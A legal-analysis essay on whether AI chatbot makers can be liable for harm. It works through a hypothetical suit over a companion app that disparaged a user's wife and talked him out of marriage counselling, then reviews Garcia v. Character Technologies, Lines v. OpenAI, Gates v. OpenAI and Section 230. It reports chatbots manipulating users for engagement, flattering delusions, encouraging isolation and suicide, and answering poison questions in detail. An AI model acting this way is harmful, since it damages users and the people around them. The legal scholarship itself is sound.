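Dale and Karen Pruitt married in 2013 and live in Ogden, Utah. In August 2025 Dale downloaded a companion app from a California company that trains its own model. He picked "devoted girlfriend" from a menu of characters and named her Tess. In the first week he mentioned his wife, and the app saved a note, "User is married to Karen". Over fourteen months he and the app exchanged 6,400 messages, about 15 a day, half of them from the app. Whenever he stayed away for a day, it sent him a notification, usually around midnight because he tended to answer then. One read "Still awake? I hate sharing you."

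The app disparaged Karen in about forty messages, and in nine of those it brought her up after Dale had changed the subject. When he wrote in May 2026 that he had booked a marriage counsellor, the app replied that he would be "paying a stranger to talk you out of being happy", and he cancelled the next morning. He moved out in October. Karen found the chats on the family tablet and sued the company in December, five months before Utah abolishes the claim.

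The disparaging messages are plausible. Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a search engine's chatbot rather than a companion app, called itself Sydney and made romantic advances to the journalist Kevin Roose. When he rejected them, it told him, "You're married but you don't love your spouse".

Karen has to prove that she and Dale had a loving marriage, that he lost that love, and that the company's wrongful conduct caused the loss. The first two should be fairly easy to prove because Dale described his feelings almost daily. In September 2025 he told Tess that he still loved his wife, and by the next summer he was calling her "my roommate". The company would point to his first week, when he wrote that he had been lonely in the marriage for two years. But a lonely marriage can still have some love in it, so the main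 dispute would be over the company's conduct.

### Who is responsible for what Tess wrote

The company's simplest defence is that Tess is a tool and Dale was the one using it. OpenAI is making a similar argument in the closest real case to Karen's, in which an insurer is suing it because a ChatGPT user broke an agreement. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and gave up the right to pursue it further. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, so she fired her lawyers and had it draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion, but she then filed dozens more documents.

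In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, Nippon Life is asking for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Zeller (2026), a lawyer for a security company. One of its claims is tortious interference with a contract, which requires that an outsider knew of a contract and intentionally induced someone to break it. A restaurant owner can bring the same claim against a rival who poaches his chef. Alienation of affection is similar, with a marriage in place of the contract. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, writing that "ChatGPT is not a person", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Zeller summarises another part of OpenAI's argument as "The user made the choices."

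Karen would answer that Dale chose his own messages but did not write the replies. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the system as a person. They point out that American statutes already let a computer conclude a sale that no human has reviewed, and that the business is bound because it decided to use the computer for sales. In their words, quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Huntington made the point more simply in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, saying that users of companion apps are really in a relationship with a tech company.

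The company might also cite *Jackson v. Righter* (1995), in which a husband in Utah sued two software companies, Novell and Univel, over his wife's involvement with a supervisor. The court held the companies not liable because the romance was outside the scope of the supervisor's job. According to *Case Summaries*, a digest of court decisions, it added that knowing of such a relationship is not enough for an employer to anticipate an alienation claim. Unlike the supervisor's romance, however, Tess's affection was the service that the company offered and Dale had signed up for.

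Karen should win this part of the argument. The company trained the model, wrote the character and sent the messages, so a court could not plausibly attribute them to anyone else. Her case would be weaker if another user had designed Tess, as some platforms allow, because the company could then blame that user. If the company had rented its model from a larger developer, Karen would probably have a weak case against that developer, since the character, the saved note and the notifications would all belong to the app.

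### Whether anyone intended it

A company can be responsible for what its chatbot writes without having meant to break up a marriage. In its court filings, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have" the knowledge and intent that Nippon Life's claims require, because it generates text by predicting the most appropriate words. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two replies from Nippon Life. The first is that OpenAI itself had the intent, which lay in how it trained the model. The second is that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise, which courts usually take as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. The case was still pending in October 2026.

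The second reply relies on Gervais and Nay, who tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Without claiming that AI is conscious, they argue that legal intent never described anyone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case they discuss, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Karen could argue that Tess's messages should likewise be judged by what they conveyed, and that an app that returned to the subject of a man's wife nine times was pursuing a goal.

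This argument is clever, but it probably fails. In contract cases, courts look at appearances to protect the person who relied on them, and Karen did not rely on the messages because she did not see them until Dale had left. In her kind of case, intent is what distinguishes people who deliberately interfere in a marriage from people whom someone else's spouse happens to love. That distinction is about blame, and it is odd to blame anyone for a sentence that no human chose. Nine messages out of 3,200 are also weak evidence of a plan.

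Gervais and Nay quote the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who think AI programs are best seen as risky agents without intentions. The law can deal with such agents by attributing intentions to them or by requiring reasonable behaviour. If a judge preferred the second approach, Karen would have the beginnings of a negligence case but no alienation claim.

She would do better to look for intent in the company's design choices. People at the company decided that the app should send romantic messages to users who had stayed away, and that it should learn when each user was most likely to answer. They also wrote the description of a devoted girlfriend. Their motive is clear, since companion companies depend on sustained engagement and longer chats give them more data, as Browning explains. In alienation cases, malice does not require ill will, only intentional conduct that would probably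 affect the marriage. A woman who wrote to a married man at midnight for fourteen months to say that she hated sharing him would seem to meet that standard, though the same messages from an app might not.

The company would reply that it wanted Dale to keep talking and had no interest in whether he loved his wife. It might add that plenty of married people use such apps without harm. The messages criticizing her are a particular problem for Karen because they may be a by-product of sycophancy. The model agreed with Dale when he complained, and no employee had decided that it should disparage users' wives.

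An internal document could change this if it showed that the company had tested a version of Tess that never criticised a user's partner, found that people sent 8% fewer messages, and decided not to release it. Karen could then argue that someone had deliberately kept the disparagement because it was good for business, and a jury could reasonably call that malice. But she could get internal documents only if her case survived the company's first motion to dismiss. A ruling for OpenAI on intent in the Nippon Life case would therefore hurt her, even though it would not bind a court in Utah.

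Kalish accuses OpenAI of trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice while also describing it as a mere text predictor. The two descriptions are compatible, since software can be useful without intending anything. A companion company would find it harder to call its product a text predictor if its advertisements promised that Tess cares about you. Nippon Life has also given the court OpenAI's own account of how its AI agents hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Engineers often talk this way, and it would be strange if a figure of speech decided the case, but jurors might remember it.

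### Whether a saved note is knowledge

A defendant who did not know that someone was married has a good defence. Nippon Life also has to prove knowledge, in its case of a settlement, and it argues that ChatGPT was "aware" of the agreement because Dela Torre had described it in the chat.

Karen has better evidence than that. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so the app had to save the note about Karen and add it to the text the model received each time Dale came back. The company therefore had its own record of the marriage, and its software used that record to write to him.

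The company would say that no employee ever read the note. If storing a fact counted as knowing it, an email provider would know about every affair arranged through its servers. That objection is serious, but an email provider does not use what it stores to write romantic messages. It would be better to distinguish between storing a fact and using it. An expert could test how much the note mattered by rerunning Dale's conversations without it, if the company had kept the old model. If the midnight messages stopped mentioning "sharing" him, the company would struggle to argue that it had only stored the information.

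Utah's standard also helps Karen, because having reason to know of the damage can be enough there. She may not need to show that a particular employee knew about her, though her case would be even stronger if one did. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI has human reviewers who evaluate ChatGPT's output. If a reviewer at Tess's company had read even a few of Dale's chats, the argument about databases would hardly matter.

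On balance, the note should be enough. Unfortunately, this might lead companies to stop saving such notes, which an app could also use to be more careful with married users.

### Dale started it

Dale downloaded the app, chose a girlfriend from a menu and wrote the first message. He knew she was fictional. Character.AI cited the fictional nature of its characters in answering a complaint that a chatbot had posed as a doctor and given an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. It said that its characters are "intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat has prominent disclaimers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thinks this defence may be hard to sustain because the chatbot's claims about its credentials were so specific.

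A disclaimer would protect the maker even less against Karen's claim, because she does not say that anyone deceived her husband. He could know that Tess is software and still cancel the counsellor on Tess's advice. Dale's consent would not be a defence either.

Dale's choice still matters in other ways. To show inducement in Mississippi, Karen would have to rely on the notifications and the message about the counsellor, because almost everything else the app sent was a reply to Dale. In Utah she would not need to show who started it, but the jury would still consider his eagerness when weighing the causes of the separation.

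Exactly what Dale chose also matters. He asked for devotion, which need not include contempt for his wife. Huntington mentions a "possessive boyfriend" character that companies designed to mimic an abusive partner, and says that other companions become abusive over time, often to the user's surprise. Suppose the menu had offered a mistress who wants you to leave your wife, and Dale had picked her. The company could say that he got the character he chose, and that a man who chooses such a character is probably already close to leaving his wife. But Karen could prove intent much more easily, because someone at the company would have written a character whose whole purpose was to end a marriage.

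### Outweighing everything else

Under Utah's strict test of causation, the app would have to outweigh every other cause combined. Karen would probably lose on this point even if she had won every earlier argument.

Karen's best evidence is from May 2026. One Tuesday night, the app advised Dale against going to an appointment with a counsellor, and by Wednesday morning he had cancelled it. Few plaintiffs in these cases have evidence this precise. But the company would ask how she knows that he would have gone, or that counselling would have worked. It would also bring up the two lonely years before he had heard of the app, and note that only about one in eighty of the app's messages disparaged her. Karen could answer that the other 3,160 did more damage, because they drew his affection to the app.

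The jury would then have to divide the blame for Dale's conversations with the app. When he complained about his wife and the app agreed, he had partly caused its reply. Under Utah's test, his part counts against Karen's claim, as do his lies to her and his decision to open the app every night for over a year. Jurors can ask what a human lover wanted and did on her own account, but apart from sending notifications, Tess did almost nothing that Dale had not prompted in some way. The experiments on sycophancy fall far short of showing that the app outweighed everything else in this marriage.

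### If Dale had asked a general assistant

Now suppose Dale never downloaded the companion app. He used a general assistant for work, which didn't play a girlfriend or send him notifications. Over the same fourteen months, he also had sixty conversations with it about Karen. It called her reluctance to discuss money at dinner "a form of control" and, in the last month, suggested a trial separation.

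Knowledge of the marriage would be easy to show, because every one of those conversations was about it. The facts are also closer to those in Nippon Life, in which a user asked whether someone was manipulating her, was told yes, and acted on it. The driver in the car recording that Futurism described also got the answer she wanted, and muttered "that's right" and "see?" as she listened.

Intent would be much harder to show. A company that sells a general assistant wants it to answer questions and gains little from a user's affection. If its published rules discourage the assistant from deciding whether a couple should part, as OpenAI's statement about break-ups does, the advice to separate looks like a failure to follow those rules. The product may then be defective, or the maker may have been careless, but neither is alienation of affection. Karen could look at when the company adopted its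 rules. Nippon Life emphasizes that OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, after Dela Torre had filed many of her documents. A late change suggests that a company had learned of a problem, but it does not show that the company had wanted the problem before.

The company could also claim the privilege of an invited adviser, unless the advice to separate was reckless. Its free-speech argument would be stronger than the companion company's, because this case would be only about advice. It could also argue that the husband, who asked sixty times what was wrong with his wife, was probably unhappy before he started asking.

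### If Karen sued the chief executive

Finally, suppose the Pruitts lived in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Dale used the companion app as in the original case. The state allows the claim only against a natural person, so Karen sued the company's chief executive instead of the company.

Plaintiffs sometimes name executives as defendants in cases about chatbots. In November 2026 James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder, sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). But executives are generally liable for wrongs they personally commit or direct, not simply because they run a company that did something wrong.

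Living in North Carolina would help Karen in one way. She would have to prove that the app was the controlling or effective cause of the loss, which is easier than proving that it outweighed all other causes combined. Almost everything else would be harder. The saved note would show what the company's software had on file, but the chief executive never saw it. Courts in the state might also lack jurisdiction over him. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina kept Heather Ammel's case because Kyrsten Sinema had herself written to a man she knew had a home and family there. The chief executive sent no messages himself, and a court would not automatically treat his company's messages as his own.

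Karen's strongest case against him would need emails showing that his staff had warned him married users were leaving their spouses, and that he had ordered them to make the girlfriend more jealous because jealous characters kept people subscribed. He would then have personally done something that would probably affect marriages. Even so, a judge might think that he had no particular marriage in mind, or that Karen was suing him to get around a statute that protects his company.

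The claim would be much stronger against someone who runs a small app alone, though he would probably have very little money to pay damages. He might write the characters himself, read customers' chats to see what keeps them paying, and notice that one customer keeps mentioning a wife in Raleigh. If he then adjusted the character to win that customer over, he would be a natural person who knew of the marriage and deliberately interfered with it, and the software would be little more than his means of communicating with the husband.

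### The strongest version

Karen's best case is the original one, against the company in Utah. It combines romance, a record of the marriage and messages the company sent Dale unprompted. She could probably establish that the company was responsible for Tess's words and had reason to know about the marriage. A judge might still dismiss the case for lack of intent, and without something like the shelved test, that would be defensible. If she got to a jury, she would probably lose under Utah's rule on causation. She would have a somewhat better chance on the same facts in Mississippi if the jury regarded the notifications as enticement, and she would not be under pressure there to act before the claim was abolished.

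The case against the general assistant would most likely fail on intent, before a court had to decide why the marriage ended. The case against the chief executive would fail because he did nothing to the Pruitts himself. Karen can most convincingly accuse a company of carelessness or bad design, because it built something likely to hurt people like her and did not take enough care to prevent that harm.

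## Garcia v. Character Technologies: product or speech?

Most lawsuits accusing chatbot companies of bad design have so far been over suicides and breakdowns, not marriages. The best-known ruling concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to feel he was in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which told him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's romantic interest. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died by suicide.

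Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had previously worked. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused almost all of their requests in an *Order* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could win if she proved them.

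### Defects in the app, not ideas in it

Strict liability applies to products, not services, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida's courts follow a legal guide whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair, so it offers little guidance on software. Courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content.

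Conway found a better comparison in a Florida case about the taxi app Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of any check on users' ages, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The conversations about sex and suicide were content, but Conway reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

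This line is easy to draw for Lyft, because an app that distracts drivers is dangerous whatever it displays. It is much harder for a chatbot, because designing one largely means training it to produce some words rather than others. In the invented case of Karen and Dale Pruitt, the midnight notifications and the saved note about Karen are fairly clearly part of the design. The app's message that a counsellor would talk Dale out of being happy looks like expression. Karen would have to argue that the app wrote it because of how the company had trained and tested the model, and the company would answer that she was really suing over an opinion.

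### Whether anyone is speaking

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the characters' output is speech that users have a right to receive. In its motion, as quoted by the think tank AEI, the company said courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss such claims against media and technology companies. It compared its characters with those in video games, which the US Supreme Court has held are protected speech.

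Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had said that its characters resembled protected media but had not explained how. Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm carries out the choice of a platform's owners if they write it to remove posts that take a certain view, but that it is less clear that any human has made an expressive choice if the owners leave the decision to a language model.

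*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. An AEI commentary warns that a final ruling that output is not speech would discourage people from developing generative AI. A more basic objection is that if the right belongs to the listener, it should not matter much who or what wrote the words. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour is abusive can learn something from the reply even though no human chose it.

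Barrett's reasoning would help Karen on speech if no human had chosen Tess's words, but the same fact would make intent harder for her to prove in an alienation case. She may be safer challenging the timing of the notifications. In a 2026 ruling on a California law about children's social media feeds, a federal judge said that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That case was about selecting posts, not writing them, but an app that works out when a married man is most likely to answer makes a similar prediction.

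### What else survived, and what Conway dismissed

On the negligence claim, the parties disputed whether the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company had the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. But in Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, and can control that risk, must take precautions. Conway held that releasing the app had created such a risk. The word "others" leaves some room for claims by people who never used the chatbot.

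The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not said she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings. Conway knew of no rule that required Garcia to say so, and Garcia had alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger.

Three other claims went forward.

- Garcia alleged that the app had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Neither side had argued the point properly, so Conway let it stand.
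- She also alleged deceptive trade practices, because characters insisted that they were real people.
- Her claim for unjust enrichment concerned Sewell's subscription fees and personal data, which she said the defendants should not be allowed to keep.

The only claim Conway dismissed for good was intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that in Florida, conduct outrageous enough for this claim typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's conversations took place on a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, the defendants had directed it at Sewell, not his mother, who was not present. Karen would have the same problem, because the app sent its messages to Dale.

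### A settlement, and more lawsuits

Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The case settled in January 2026. In a related suit by a Colorado family, the parties told the court on 6 January that they had an agreement in principle. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and Conway never returned to the question of speech. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

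Many more plaintiffs have sued since. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) calls the group "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

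In April, the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI had argued that the case should give way to the state proceedings. Seeborg replied that theories such as failure to warn depend on which specific risks a company knew about, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk to others, the Daily Journal reported. The ruling was procedural, but by the same reasoning, proof that a company knew its chatbot could encourage suicide would not show it knew the chatbot could break up a couple.

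OpenAI has disputed the product theory in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

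The argument that users make their own choices is strong when a user already knows what he wants and asks for facts he could find in a library. It is weaker when the plaintiff says the chatbot changed what the user wanted. Dale was lonely when he downloaded the app, but he had not decided to leave his wife.

Google faces similar suits. In July 2026 it failed to end a defamation case by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck must treat the output as statements Google is responsible for, whereas someone suing over a defective product would rather not call the output expression. A North Carolina couple has sued Google for product liability, alleging that Gemini on school laptops coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning suicide (Law360's *Google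 Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). None of these rulings settles whether a chatbot is a product.

### Section 230 and words that nobody posted

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a man lies about his ex-wife on Facebook, she can sue him but generally not Meta, which owns Facebook. The protection doesn't cover content that the company itself is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

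A chatbot's replies do not look like other people's content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that a company is immune only if it did not help create the material (quoted in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in Garcia's case. A source quoted by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that AI companies doubt the defence would work.

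A company could still argue that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. A reply published in the Daily Journal, which borrows from the law professor Eugene Volokh, is that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across, so if remixing made a text someone else's, nobody would be the author of anything. I would be surprised if a court accepted the remix argument for a message like "I hate sharing you", which the app composed for one man at midnight.

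The argument is a little stronger when another user designed the character, because some of the content then comes from someone else. But Conway noted that even custom characters on Character.AI allegedly rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

Goldman has suggested that courts might treat a model and the person prompting it as co-creators, according to Reason magazine. But a company that co-wrote a message still helped to create it, so sharing authorship with the user would probably not protect the company under present law. Reason also quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers calling for a new immunity designed for generative AI.

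Courts have so far dealt mostly with AI on social media. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, and two rulings that Meta might lose its immunity where AI had enhanced or revised advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) says the more recent Meta ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), could expose platforms to liability for advertising that their AI tools produce. A chatbot that writes whole conversations is even less like a moderation tool than AI that edits advertisements.

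Even platforms that carry other people's posts no longer win easily in court. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). Meta argued that Section 230 protected it because the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*), but the judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A companion chatbot company could not make Meta's argument, because its own product generates the messages.

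The speech defence is also hard to combine with Section 230, because a company that calls a chatbot's replies its own expression undermines any claim that someone else provided them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns that companies could end up with neither protection. Character Technologies avoided part of this problem by relying on its users' right to listen instead of its own right to speak.

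### Lines v. OpenAI and the tests for a defect

If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff still has to show that it is defective. California has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers that it knew or could have known about from the science of the time.

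Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, relies on all three in a suit he filed in mid-2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* alleges that he used ChatGPT for recipes and weightlifting until its GPT-4o model drew him into long conversations about religion. In March 2025 he wrote that he believed he was the son of man but worried that this was a delusion. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it might be a divine calling, and later wrote to him as Jesus. He attempted suicide at the end of the month and survived.

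The complaint accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to isolate him from friends and family. It cites a memory feature that was on by default, humanlike language, constant agreement, and questions at the end of replies that kept him talking. It alleges that these features replaced his relationships with a confidant that was always available and never said no. On the day of the attempt, ChatGPT allegedly assured him that the people in his life would carry on largely unaffected without him. This alleged assurance is the most direct evidence about relatives. The rest of the case for isolation is inferred from features that also have ordinary uses.

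Those features are hard to call defective under the consumer-expectations test, because people expect a chatbot to be available at all hours and many now expect it to flatter them. The complaint instead alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, which is much easier to accept. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated California cases, also rely on what an ordinary customer would expect. In Dale's case, a jury would have to decide what someone expects of a devoted girlfriend persona chosen from a menu. That person would certainly expect affection and perhaps some jealousy, but probably not advice to skip counselling.

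The risk-benefit test suits isolation better, because a jury can consider each feature and ask what a safer version would have cost. A memory that recalls a user's medication is useful, and OpenAI could also have used it to notice that a man with bipolar disorder was getting worse. The complaint argues that safer designs were feasible because OpenAI already blocked requests that infringed copyright. This comparison is weak, since recognising a request for a protected work is much easier than recognising mania over several weeks. Better evidence comes from October 2025, when Lines asked to speak with God and ChatGPT answered that it could not impersonate a divine being. That shows the safeguard was feasible by October, but not necessarily in March.

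The hypothetical internal document about a shelved version of Tess would help Karen more in a product liability case than in an alienation case, because she would not need to prove intent. It might be enough to show that the company had a safer design and rejected it. She would still have to persuade a court that a broken marriage is an injury covered by product liability law.

On warnings, the complaint alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to users' families as well as to users, and that a proper warning would have led Lines's friends and relatives to discourage or monitor his use. It is unclear how a notice on his screen would have reached them, or whether he would have heeded it when he thought he was talking to Jesus. What OpenAI knew at the time is also disputed. The complaint cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and puts this at about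 800,000 people. With 800 million weekly users, the correct figure is 560,000. But OpenAI published the estimate seven months after the attempt. Research it released on 21 March 2025, a week before the attempt, is closer in time and subject because it linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness, although it found only a correlation.

Causation may be the hardest thing for Lines to prove. He had a manic episode on a flight in February, before ChatGPT wrote the worst of the messages, so OpenAI can blame his illness. His lawyers answer that he had managed the illness until then with treatment and human support.

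### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so Lines does not have to work out which company to blame. Garcia had to, and Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway nevertheless allowed two theories of liability against Google.

One theory treated Google as a component supplier. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product that became defective as a result. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had supplied computing power without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this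 with a case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not amount to substantial participation.

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Google's employees had studied the dangers of its earlier chatbot model, on which the app was allegedly based. Google had also tailored its services to Character Technologies. In 2023, by contrast, the Supreme Court had declined to hold Twitter liable for giving terrorists the same service it gave everyone else.

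Most companion apps that rent a model probably have a more distant relationship with the model's developer. If a developer sells access to thousands of businesses on standard terms and knows nothing about a particular app, a plaintiff would struggle to show either substantial participation or actual knowledge. She would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

Research on sycophancy supports both companies' likely defenses. A developer could blame the deployer's instructions, since Cheng and colleagues made the same model flattering or critical by changing only its instructions. The deployer could reply that the developer sold it a sycophantic model, since Anthropic reduced sycophancy by changing how it trained its models. A sensible division would hold the deployer responsible for the character, the saved notes and the notifications, and the developer responsible for tendencies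 that persist whatever the deployer's instructions. If the deployer had trained the model further, an expert could compare the model before and after that training.

In California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46(b) of the state's Civil Code, which Lines's complaint quotes, bars that defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The companies could still deny that the chatbot caused the harm, or blame each other. A wife with a plausible claim against both would therefore do well to sue both, since the deployer probably has her husband's messages and the developer has the tests of how readily its model flatters people.

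## Gates v. OpenAI: claims by people who never used the chatbot

Megan Garcia sued over her son's use of a chatbot, and Michael Lines had used one himself. James Gates, a cybersecurity professional in Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT wrote to his estranged wife. His complaint, filed in San Francisco on 5 November 2026, alleges that ChatGPT deepened her mistrust as the marriage failed and then helped her plan to poison him. It describes two injuries, a broken marriage and an attempt on his life, which the law treats very differently.

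### What Gates alleges

The wife had routinely used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she asked it about her marriage, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. Gates alleges that it became "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her growing belief that he was spying on her and meant to leave her and her children with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that she allegedly came to believe he was abusive, and that Gates accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. Later she asked about poison, saying her husband might use it on her. ChatGPT allegedly answered in detail and told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

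Gates fell violently ill in July 2025 and recovered. In September he found a handwritten note that included reminders to clear his wife's conversations and log out of ChatGPT, and he took it to the police. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination, but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. Alice 95.5's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reported that they could not prove an "overt act", partly because nobody had preserved the physical evidence or medical documentation.

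OpenAI responded that safety is a top priority, that it had banned the user and given information to the police, and that it had since added crisis resources and stronger safety features. According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired. The headline calls the case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting, although Gates is alive.

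Gates can continue his civil case even though the criminal case has ended. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and attempted murder requires more than preparation. Gates only has to show that his wife more likely than not poisoned him and that a flaw in ChatGPT contributed. But the missing medical evidence will weaken his case too. If the jurors decide that he had an ordinary illness, he will have only a frightening note and a failed marriage on which to base his claim.

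### Why a bystander can sue over a product

Product liability once protected few people besides the buyer. California's supreme court extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors*, a 1969 case in which a car's drive shaft allegedly came loose and the car veered into oncoming traffic. The court thought bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because they have no chance to inspect the car or choose a reputable manufacturer.

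Gates was in much the same position as that driver. He did not choose ChatGPT for his wife and presumably could not see her conversations. He also never accepted the terms of use for her account, so OpenAI would struggle to hold him to any waiver or arbitration clause in them.

The comparison with the drive shaft is limited, though, because a chatbot can hurt a non-user only through what its user does next, whereas a loose drive shaft sends the car into a stranger without anyone deciding anything.

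That also makes it harder for a non-user to argue failure to warn. As with Lines's relatives, a warning on the user's screen would not have reached Gates, and a user planning a crime would probably ignore it. Gates would do better to argue that the design was defective because ChatGPT answered questions it should have refused. He could also argue that OpenAI should have alerted him or the police, much as a therapist must sometimes warn a patient's intended victim.

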